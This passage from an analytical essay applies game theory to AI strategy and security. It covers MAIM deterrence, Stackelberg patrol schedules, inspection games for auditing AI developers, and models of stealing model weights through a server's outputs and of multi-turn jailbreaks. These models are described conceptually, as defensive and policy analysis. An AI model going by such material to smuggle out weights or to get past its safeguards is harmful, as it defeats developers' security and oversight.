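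In the game, both dangers depend on the ratio E/(wV). The rival strikes if it is more than E/(wV) sure that the leader is pushing. If the rival would lose 100 from the leader's success, it has to be 93% sure. If it would lose 1,000, because it fears permanent domination or extinction, 9% is enough. Higher stakes make the threat more believable, but they also make the rival more willing to strike on thin evidence.

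The two groups of critics may be right about different actions. If minor covert interference costs the rival 5 and works a quarter of the time, it is worthwhile at 20% certainty, even when V is 100. The threat of an open attack could lack credibility at almost any level of certainty. The result might be constant low-level sabotage that never stops the race.

In the game, a strike adds less to the risk of war if a war has already begun over something else, so E falls. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

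### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work and find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. Under MAD, an attack crosses a clear line, and its victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would very likely survive and reach their targets. The weapons stay under human control, and both sides understand all of this.

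Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the list is the wrong test, because MAD deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation, while MAIM deters an AI project by threatening to disrupt it before it succeeds. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state doesn't need to survive a first strike to carry out such a threat, and the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. This answers the objections about attribution and retaliation, but the state must still be able to detect the project and sabotage it effectively, as t and w show.

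The difference also makes MAIM harder to keep stable. According to Mazarr, the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to profit from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. In a related comparison, Tan argues that waiting preserves the peace in a nuclear standoff but offers no such protection in his AGI race. The more destructive nuclear retaliation would be, the more a state would need to gain from a first strike to make it worthwhile. MAIM is meant to make waiting safer by giving states a way to stop a rival later, but a state that doubts it will still have that chance has a reason to strike now.

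In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to another part of nuclear strategy, Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can take a step that might lead to one. Each step on an escalation ladder adds some risk of war in this way. This makes threats to take the early steps easier to believe, but it also means a threat can lead to war even if both sides want to stop.

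A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. But Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, though it need not be peaceful. In the example with 5% false alarms, the leader pushes almost half the time.

### Resilience as an alternative

Two RAND proposals from 2026 try to reduce the reasons for striking rather than organise the threats. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would improve its intelligence gathering, stay close to the frontier and prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry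 and for ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

In the game, resilience lowers V, the rival's loss if the leader succeeds. If V falls from 100 to 60, the rival would prevent an average loss of 45 by striking but lose 70. It therefore waits, which removes both the risk of a preventive war and the threat that held the leader back. Frelinger and Mueller accept giving up that threat because their strategy is not meant to restrict progress towards AGI.

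Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one country could dominate the other. In that case, G is small too, and the rival loses little by letting the leader advance. If a recursion produced a large lead within months, or the leader lost control of its system, the rival would regret having given up the means to intervene. Delaney therefore recommends research on verification whichever strategy governments prefer. Better verification would make a push easier to detect and reduce false alarms under MAIM, and would let governments check each other's promises under Mazarr's plan.

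## Attackers who choose their targets

A state considering sabotage usually has one rival project in mind. A thief, terrorist or other criminal can compare many targets and attack the one with the weakest defence. Estimates of each target's risk based on past attacks can therefore be wrong, because protecting the most likely target changes where the next attack comes.

### Risk scores that hold the attacker still

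A common way to rank targets is to multiply threat (the probability that someone attacks), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). The US Department of Homeland Security has used a method based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that this formula can misdirect spending.

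Suppose one guard can cover one of two targets. An attack always fails at a guarded target and always succeeds at an unguarded one. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on the first target and 4 from a successful attack on the second. In the past, 80% of attacks were on the first target. Without a guard, the first target scores 0.8 × 1 × 10 = 8 and the second scores 0.2 × 1 × 4 = 0.8, so the guard always stands at the first. The analysis then predicts an average loss of 0.8 per attack. But an attacker who sees the guard will always attack the second target, and the defender will lose 4 each time.

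The defender can do better by moving the guard unpredictably. If the guard covers the first target with probability p, an attack there causes an average loss of 10(1 − p), and an attack on the second causes an average loss of 4p. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible picks the target with the larger average loss. The defender minimizes that loss by making the two equal, which gives p = 5/7 and an average loss of about 2.9.

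| Guard's schedule | Attacks stay 80% to 20% | Attacker sees the schedule and adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the first target | 0.8 | 4 |
| At the first with probability 5/7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| At each half the time | 4.4 | 5 |

If the attacker never adapts, moving the guard raises the average loss from 0.8 to 2.9. On these figures, a defender should still guard the first target all the time if it thinks the attacker is less than 64% likely to adapt.

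Cox also objects that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors. Suppose a building is full by day, when security stops 90% of attackers, and empty and unguarded at night. If a successful attack costs 100 by day and nothing at night, and attacks are equally likely at either time, the average vulnerability is 55% and the average consequence is 50. Their product is 27.5, but the true average loss per attack is 5. Another of Cox's objections is that the scores don't show how much a defence would help. In the guard example, posting the guard at the first target leaves the second target's score at 0.8, even though an adaptive attacker raises the real risk there to 4.

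Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2010. They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of a terrorist attack and judging that of a natural disaster, since both judgments depend on what the analyst currently knows. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers, unlike natural disasters, can respond to the analysis. For example, an attacker who obtains a ranking of five possible attacks might always pick the third, expecting strong defences against the top two and little chance of success with the bottom two. The top two attacks then never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the ranking and picks the first, the top-ranked attack happens even if the ranking was random.

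Secrecy doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can learn things that the defender can't. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. If the attacker knows only these odds, it should choose B, so the defender should put all the protection there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it will turn to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

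In their view, a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can research should choose the defence with the smallest average loss in the worst case. In this example, the attacker might be able to research neither attack, only B, or both. Across these cases, the average loss could be as high as 342,000 lives if the defender protects only against B, but at most 144,000 if it protects against both.

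Brown and Cox draw a doubtful conclusion from the example, that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because it sometimes finds that neither will work and doesn't attack. But the attacks it does launch always succeed. Without any defences, an attacker who can research both kills 720,000 people on average, compared with 600,000 for one who can research neither.

Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. Evidence from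 practice was still needed to show whether the alternative would work on real problems.

### Committing to a random schedule

Cox proposes instead to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that gives the defender the best result. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. In a Stackelberg security game, the leader has too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to a random schedule. The attacker may watch for weeks and learn the odds that each target is guarded, but can't tell where the guards will be on a given day.

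*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses a small table to show how commitment can help. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, row a is better for the leader whichever column the follower chooses. The follower expects a and chooses c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between the rows, the follower gets 0.5 on average from either column, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower chooses d. The leader can ensure that the follower chooses d by playing b slightly more than half the time. Commitment helps because the leader sometimes plays b, which it would never do once the follower's choice was settled.

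In the guard example, commitment brings no such gain. The defender's loss is the attacker's gain, and in a two-player zero-sum game like this, the Stackelberg and Nash answers are the same. If both sides chose simultaneously, the guard would still cover the first target with probability 5/7. The attacker would strike it with probability 2/7, because at that rate the guard can't gain by changing its odds. That is far below the 80% in the historical record.

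Real security games are seldom zero-sum, since an attacker may gain publicity even from a failed attack. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best schedule to commit to is still a Nash equilibrium schedule if the attacker strikes only one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. In their simulations, exceptions were very rare when only the condition on guards failed, but fairly common when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

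Commitment also reduces what the attacker needs to know. An attacker who has seen the schedule can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, but the defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs.

### Trials at an airport and in wildlife reserves

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007 to make Stackelberg schedules. It chose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and, from November 2007, which of the eight terminals dog teams would patrol. Its inputs were the damage an attack could do at each place, the chance of catching the attacker there, and several types of attacker with different aims. The model for the dog teams included up to 784 possible placements and an attack on any terminal. Officers could override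 the schedule, and the program warned them if they departed too far from its probabilities.

In simulations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six that patrolled each terminal with equal probability. On one Friday, the police scored 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. But these scores are calculated from the model's own payoffs, on the assumption that attackers respond as the model predicts. They show that ARMOR solves its game well but don't measure whether it stops more attacks. A comparison with the police's earlier practice might have favored ARMOR more, because they had alternated their checkpoints in a pattern that an attacker could learn.

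The evidence from the airport was informal. The police were pleased with the program, and officers at its checkpoints made several arrests, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car. Those arrests don't show that the program improved security, because the old checkpoints might have caught the same cars. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service adopted similar systems. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-author Milind Tambe helped to build ARMOR, credits security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. Money saved on patrols is easier to measure than attacks prevented, since terrorist attacks on any one airport are too rare for a trial to detect a change.

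Poaching is common enough to measure. A system called PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports an eight-month test in 27 areas, in which rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre where PAWS predicted high risk as where it predicted low risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports trials in two other reserves, where the researchers didn't tell the rangers which areas PAWS had rated as risky. The table combines two trials in each reserve and shows how many of the patrolled square-kilometre cells contained signs of poaching.

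| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls, Uganda | Srepok, Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | None |

Part of the Ugandan difference could come from extra searching. Rangers walked about 5 km in each high-risk cell and 2.5 km in each low-risk one. Per kilometre, they found poaching slightly less often in high-risk cells than in medium-risk ones. The Cambodian result is stronger because in the first trial, rangers found nothing in the low-risk cells, even though they walked almost as far in each of them as in each high-risk cell.

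All of these trials tested predictions of where poachers go. They did not test whether poachers move when the patrols do, or whether a game-theoretic schedule catches more poachers than an ordinary one. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports that its planning method raises detection by 30% on average, but that figure was calculated using the prediction model. The trials therefore support the predictions used in a security game better than they support the patrol schedules it produces.

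### Attackers who make mistakes

The equilibrium schedule assumes that an attacker always finds the best target. Quantal response models assume instead that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the standard version, the probability of attacking a target is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the attacker's expected payoff from that target and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response.

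With λ = 0.2 in the guard example, the best schedule covers the first target about 87% of the time instead of 71%. The second target is now clearly the better one to attack, but the attacker chooses it only 61% of the time and otherwise attacks the heavily guarded first target. The average loss falls from 2.86 to 2.62. If the attacker is fully rational, however, it always attacks the second target and the loss rises to about 3.5. The defender gains by exploiting the attacker's mistakes only if it has estimated them reasonably well.

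Rong Yang, Tambe and others tested this idea in 2011 with people playing the attacker in an online game. Defences based on quantal response did better against them than the equilibrium defence. Researchers later built models to describe the attackers' mistakes more closely. Subjective utility quantal response replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of factors the attacker notices, such as the reward and the risk of capture. Researchers estimate the weights from behaviour. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues (2015) found that a revised version that accounts for the effect of past success or failure on behaviour predicted opportunistic crime better than the original. In *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) also modelled attackers as learning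 from their own results and applying what they learn to similar targets they haven't tried.

These models suit crimes that many people commit often, with modest planning. A state intelligence service that spends a year preparing to steal one AI model probably makes fewer of the mistakes that volunteers make in an online game. It also makes too few attempts for anyone to estimate λ.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

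Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed in 2009, keeps the defender's probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, information and resources, and works out what each possible attacker would do. That gives a probability for each attack, and the defender chooses the defence with the best expected result. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as a middle way between ordinary risk analysis, which can't represent an intelligent opponent, and standard game theory, which assumes that both sides have common knowledge of the game.

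In the guard example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker values the second target at only 2 rather than 4, perhaps because an attack there would attract little attention. An attacker with this lower valuation chooses the first target unless the guard covers it more than 5/6 of the time. If the guard covers it just under 5/6 of the time, there is a 70% chance of an attack on the first target, with an average loss of 1.67, and a 30% chance of an attack on the second, with an average loss of 3.33. The defender's overall average loss is then 2.17, compared with 2.86 under the 5/7 schedule.

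The 70% threat to the first target in this calculation looks like the 80% in the old risk score, but unlike the 80%, it changes with the defence. If the guard covered the first target slightly more than 5/6 of the time, the 70% would drop to zero.

*Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out that this method requires the defender to model the attacker's whole decision as well as its own, and that both models grow exponentially as the problem becomes more complex. The attacker may also reason about the defender's reasoning, so the analyst has to decide how many layers to include. Brown and Cox's objection still applies, in a weaker form. The defender can express doubt about what the attacker knows, but needs a source for the probabilities.

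### Theft of model weights

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats the theft as a security game. An attacker has taken control of the server that runs the model and tries to smuggle the weights out inside the model's ordinary answers. It helps the defender that the weights are very large and that the computations and text the model should produce are largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of legitimate requests.

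The volume of this traffic strongly affects how long a theft takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte and the attacker can hide stolen data in 10% of what the server sends out. If the server sends out 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 1,000 days, and checks that cut the share to 1% would stretch that to about 27 years. If the server sends out a terabyte a day, the theft takes 10 days at 10% and 100 days at 1%.

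The game deliberately leaves out other routes, such as uploading the weights from a developer's laptop or stealing the hardware. A thief who can choose will switch to one of those as the checks on the server improve. Since every route yields the same weights, a developer gains little by strengthening one that is already harder than the easiest. An outsider can also send a model many questions and train a copy on the answers. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses that problem separately for a defender who knows the copier's method and one who doesn't.

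### Misuse of a running system

For misuse of a system that the developer still controls, Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a flaw. The defender first pays for testing and repair. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Five quantities settle the outcome:

- m, the rate at which the defender finds the flaw before anyone has used it
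- μ, the rate at which it repairs the flaw after a break-in
- v, the value to the attacker of each month of access
- r, the rate at which a unit of the attacker's effort finds the flaw
- c, the cost of a unit of effort

The attacker gives up if mμ is at least vr/c. Otherwise the probability of a break-in is 1 − √(mμc/vr). If v is 12 and r and c are both 1, the threshold is 12. A defender that would need one month on average to find the flaw and ten days to repair it has m = 1 and μ = 3, so mμ is 3 and the probability of a break-in is 50%. Doubling the speed of testing alone lowers that to 29%. Doubling the speed of both testing and repair raises mμ to 12, so the attacker gives up.

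Deterrence may still cost the defender more than it is worth. With the repair rate fixed, Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence pays only if raising m by one costs no more than Lc/(2vr), where L is the defender's loss per month of access. If L is 240 in the example, the limit is 10. But much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. If the company bears only a tenth of it, the limit falls to 1, and the company may leave attacks worthwhile for attackers even when deterring them would be better for society.

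The same formula shows why theft is harder to deter than misuse. A developer can close a loophole in its own system but can't repair a stolen copy. If stolen weights stay useful for a year (μ = 1/12) and the other numbers don't change, m would have to be 144, which means finding the flaw within about five hours on average.

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether testing can ever finish. Testing eventually finds every attack on a finite list if each remaining attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery and no later change undoes a repair. With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, their bound gives 95% confidence of a complete defence after 1,221 rounds. Both conditions are hard to meet. Further training, for example, can weaken earlier safeguards. If new features keep adding attacks, the defence may eventually cover each one without ever covering all of them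 at once.

Misuse often takes place over a conversation, as in a jailbreak, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safeguards. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) treats this as a sequence of moves in which the attacker sees each answer before writing the next request. Redirecting the user to a safer suggestion avoids an immediate failure but keeps the conversation going and may leave the attacker better placed later, a risk that a defence would miss if it judged each answer separately.

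Openness about defences can also help attackers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares a game in which the attacker knows whether the developer has defended its model with one in which the attacker doesn't. In the guard example, the defender can publish the 5/7 odds without increasing its average loss. But if an attacker could see the guard's position each day, the average loss under that schedule would double to 5.7, and the defender would do better to keep the guard at the first target and accept a loss of 4. AI developers might similarly publish how often they check different kinds of use without saying which accounts they will check next.

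Kim and colleagues suggest using security games to decide which training data to audit, which uses of a model to test most heavily and which model to trust with which task. Coding errors might be frequent but mild, for example, while medical errors are rarer and more harmful, so a fixed number of reviewers would divide their time according to both. These are proposals, without results comparable to those from the airport or the reserves. (Checks on whether AI firms themselves cheat raise a related problem, with an inspector who randomises.)

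### Aims, costs, numbers and a missing record

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims can use the 5/7 schedule. The defender can compute it from its own losses alone, and it holds the average loss to 2.9 whichever target the attacker prefers. The schedule protects less well when the defender has misjudged those losses or left a target off the list, a serious risk with a general-purpose AI system whose uses nobody can list in advance.

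The attacker's costs matter more for deterrence. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, halving the cost of searching for flaws doubles the product of testing and repair speeds that the defender needs. AI tools that help attackers search could lower that cost quickly, and an estimate based on last year's incidents would miss the change. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when to release an AI system, avoids such uncertainty by assuming that both sides can see the full state of the game, including whether the adversary has a working exploit, which defenders rarely know in practice.

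None of the schedules above shows how many attacks there will be. An average loss of 2.9 per attack means 29 a year with ten attackers and 290 with a hundred, but the best place for the guard is the same in both cases. A security game can therefore help a company divide a fixed budget between defences, but it doesn't give the total risk, which the company needs to know to set the size of the budget.

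There are almost no records of catastrophic attacks. The Murchison Falls data, by contrast, contained 2,602 positive records from six years, and even Srepok, where the data were sparsest, had 155. If the annual probability of catastrophic misuse of AI were as high as 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years of comparable conditions, and conditions change as the systems improve. Jailbreak logs and results from paid testers are more plentiful, but Kim and colleagues list learning an attacker model from such limited data as an unsolved problem. The people in those logs may also differ from the few who would attempt a catastrophe, both in their goals and in how carefully they hide.

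## Audits of firms that may cheat

Unlike the attackers in the previous section, who can hide and some of whom will strike only once, an AI developer has offices, employees and records, so an inspector can return to it year after year. Economists model this relationship with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting legal obligations that they have an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

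### Why neither side settles on one choice

Suppose the law requires a firm to run costly safety tests. The firm either complies or cheats by skipping them. The inspector decides whether to inspect without knowing what the firm has done. The numbers are invented:

- Cheating saves the firm 4, which it keeps even if the inspector catches it.
- An inspection always reveals cheating, and the firm then pays a fine of 10.
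- An inspection costs the inspector 1.
- Cheating costs the inspector 8, for example through harm to the public, unless an inspection catches it in time.

The firm's payoff comes first in each cell. The fine goes to the state, so it doesn't affect the inspector's payoff.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm cheats** | −6, −1 | 4, −8 |

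If the inspector stays away, the firm cheats. If the firm cheats, the inspector prefers to inspect, and the firm then prefers to comply. But if the firm complies, the inspector saves 1 by staying away, and the firm then prefers to cheat again. One side gains by switching in every cell, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two choices. If the inspector inspects with probability q, the firm gets 4 − 10q on average by cheating and 0 by complying, so it is indifferent when q = 40%. If the firm cheats with probability p, an inspection saves 8p on average and costs 1, so the inspector is indifferent when p = 12.5%.

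### Larger fines and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Doubling the fine to 20 changes the firm's average payoff from cheating to 4 − 20q, so the inspection rate falls to 20%. The cheating rate stays at 12.5% because it depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. With fewer inspections, more of the cheating goes uncaught.

| Fine | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Chance of uncaught cheating |
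|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |

The first row is different because a fine of 3 is less than the gain from cheating, so the firm cheats even when it is certain of an inspection. Raising the fine from 3 to 5 therefore reduces cheating a great deal, but raising it further doesn't.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, built a general argument on this result. Like Brown and Cox in the previous section, he objected to treating an opponent as a force of nature. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because the police patrol less when drivers obey the law. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint in the sand.

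He applied the argument to regulated industries and concluded that larger fines don't change how firms behave in equilibrium. Rewards for compliance don't either, for the same reason. A government that wants fewer violations has to change the inspector's payoffs. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the benefit of catching a violation would halve the cheating rate to 6.25%.

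Tsebelis accepted that a larger fine might reduce violations until the police adjusted. He cited a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin as indirect evidence for his conclusion. The review found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime, but Nagin thought the evidence too poor to support any firm conclusion, so the review hardly favours Tsebelis's model over its rivals.

Tsebelis also extended the result to games with many kinds of crime. He relied on a theorem that a two-player game with no equilibrium in fixed choices has exactly one mixed equilibrium, but this is false in general. Suppose two players each choose one of two rooms and one side of a coin. If they are in the same room, one wins when the coins match and the other wins when they differ. If they are in different rooms, both lose heavily. No fixed choices are stable, but each room has its own mixed equilibrium. The result for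 the two-by-two game is still correct.

The following year, the journal published two critiques and a reply under the title *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990). Bianco argued that the model should be a repeated game, while Ordeshook attacked other parts of the argument. Spengler contrasts Tsebelis's result with an earlier one by the economist Gary Becker, who found that the best deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection. In Becker's model the government sets the detection rate, whereas Tsebelis's inspector reconsiders it whenever the firm's behaviour changes. Which of them is right about a particular law therefore depends on whether the inspector can commit to a detection rate.

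### An inspector who commits to a rate

Suppose the inspector makes a public, irrevocable commitment to inspect 41% of the time. Cheating would then bring the firm 4 − 4.1 = −0.1 on average, so it always complies. The inspector loses 0.41 on average, all from inspections, compared with 1 without commitment.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, and it works like the Stackelberg schedules for airport guards described above. It also makes a larger fine useful again. If the fine is 20, a committed inspector needs to inspect only slightly more than 20% of the time to prevent cheating, half as often as with the smaller fine.

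Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium also holds when the players move one after the other. This is half right when the inspector moves first, because the inspection rate is almost the same but the cheating rate falls from 12.5% to zero. He argued that police who patrolled more than the equilibrium rate would want to cut back once the public obeyed, but a committed inspector can't cut back.

The inspector is tempted to cut back, because it loses 1 on every inspection of a compliant firm and finds nothing. A legislature that judged inspectors by the number of violations they found would have little reason to keep funding them. Repetition can help, as Bianco's objection suggests. Suppose a public lottery decides which firms to inspect, so everyone can see if the inspector skips one. Skipping an inspection saves 1 immediately, but if firms then stop believing in the announced rate, the inspector's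 average loss rises from about 0.4 to 1 in each later round. The inspector therefore does better to keep its word if it expects at least two more rounds. If the choice of firms is secret, nobody can tell whether a missing inspection was due to chance or neglect.

*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies an inspector who cannot pay or fine a firm but can decide what it is allowed to do. If the inspector can fully commit to a policy, the most efficient firms are not inspected and the least efficient cannot take part. Firms in between are inspected at random and are rewarded if an inspection shows that they reported truthfully.

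### Illinois requires an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes inspection mandatory. Starting in 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires such an audit.

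The annual audit resembles a committed inspection rate of 100%, but an audit can miss violations. The firm's decision depends on the chance that the auditor finds the violation, multiplied by the chance that a penalty follows and the size of that penalty. The Act makes the chance of detection hard to estimate. It gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

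A penalty also depends on the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue. Like the inspector in the game, the Attorney General has to decide whether a violation is worth pursuing, and the developer may redact the audit report before sending it to the state.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day. If skipping a test brought in one extra day's revenue at little cost, the firm would gain more than the largest first fine, as in the row of the table with a fine of 3. Tsebelis mentions this case in a note, describing firms that break the law and accept the risk of going to court. The Illinois penalties alone are therefore unlikely to deter a developer that expects a large commercial gain. The law may still deter it through publicity, because the developer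 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The Act also penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework itself, so it can make violations less likely by promising less. It must publish any material change with a justification, but this requirement doesn't prohibit it from weakening its promises.

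Violations can also come to light without an audit. The Act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and protects employees who report dangers or violations. Studies of the US Congress make a similar distinction between "police patrols", which look for violations, and "fire alarms", which rely on others to report them. In the inspection game, suppose an employee reports cheating 20% of the time, early enough to prevent the harm and trigger the fine. A committed inspector then needs to inspect only 25% of the time instead of 40%. An uncommitted inspector also inspects less, but cheating rises from 12.5% to 15.6% because each inspection is less likely to find something that an employee would have missed. Once employees report more than 40% of violations, the firm complies without any inspections.

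### When the firm pays its auditor

In Illinois, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The General Assembly barred either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibited payments that depend on the audit's findings, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 1 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for another five years if it reports no violations. A critical report would cost it 5. If it hides a violation, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost it all its other business. Honesty is more profitable only if that business is worth more than 50, as much as ten such clients. Few companies develop frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them might never have that much to lose. A regulator could reduce the incentive to hide violations by assigning auditors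 to firms or by giving each auditor a fixed term during which the firm could not dismiss it.

California has focused on who may conduct audits. Under a law approved in September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), the state will open a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. A removed auditor would also lose business with other clients, which gives auditors more reason not to hide a violation. The law helps most if auditors have many clients outside frontier AI.

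An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited firm for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, they can't seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit, but they can afterward. An auditor who hopes to work for the firm therefore has another reason to avoid offending it.

A second California law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state to develop a procedure by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the firms they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No firm has to hire one. If a firm is later sued for harm caused by its AI system, a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Firms that expect a good result therefore have a reason to volunteer, but a firm that is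 cheating can decline. The law catches few cheats unless customers, insurers or courts treat the lack of an audit as a warning sign.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host should make each additional check cheaper, because they would already be on site. In the game without commitment, cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.1 lowers the cheating rate from 12.5% to 1.25%. But the firm can withdraw its invitation, and no law sets a penalty for what the evaluators find. If the evaluators also need the firm's permission to publish, the firm may face no penalty. It would then gain 4 by cheating, even if the evaluators saw everything.

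Outside investigators can also depend on the firm for their tools. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, while investigating the Hugging Face attack. Without that access, METR might have checked far less, but an investigator that relies on a firm's help has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR also used a model from the same family as those in the attack, and that model might share their weaknesses.

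### Private regulators in competition

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposes that governments decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition could encourage regulators to develop better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator unless the government checks the regulators' work.

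Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model such a market with evolutionary game theory, the approach behind the race experiments above. They warn against "bounty incentives", which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn to be careful with regulators that invest in good tests, so those regulators catch little and earn too little to justify the investment. They recommend "vigilant incentives" instead, under which the government rewards regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

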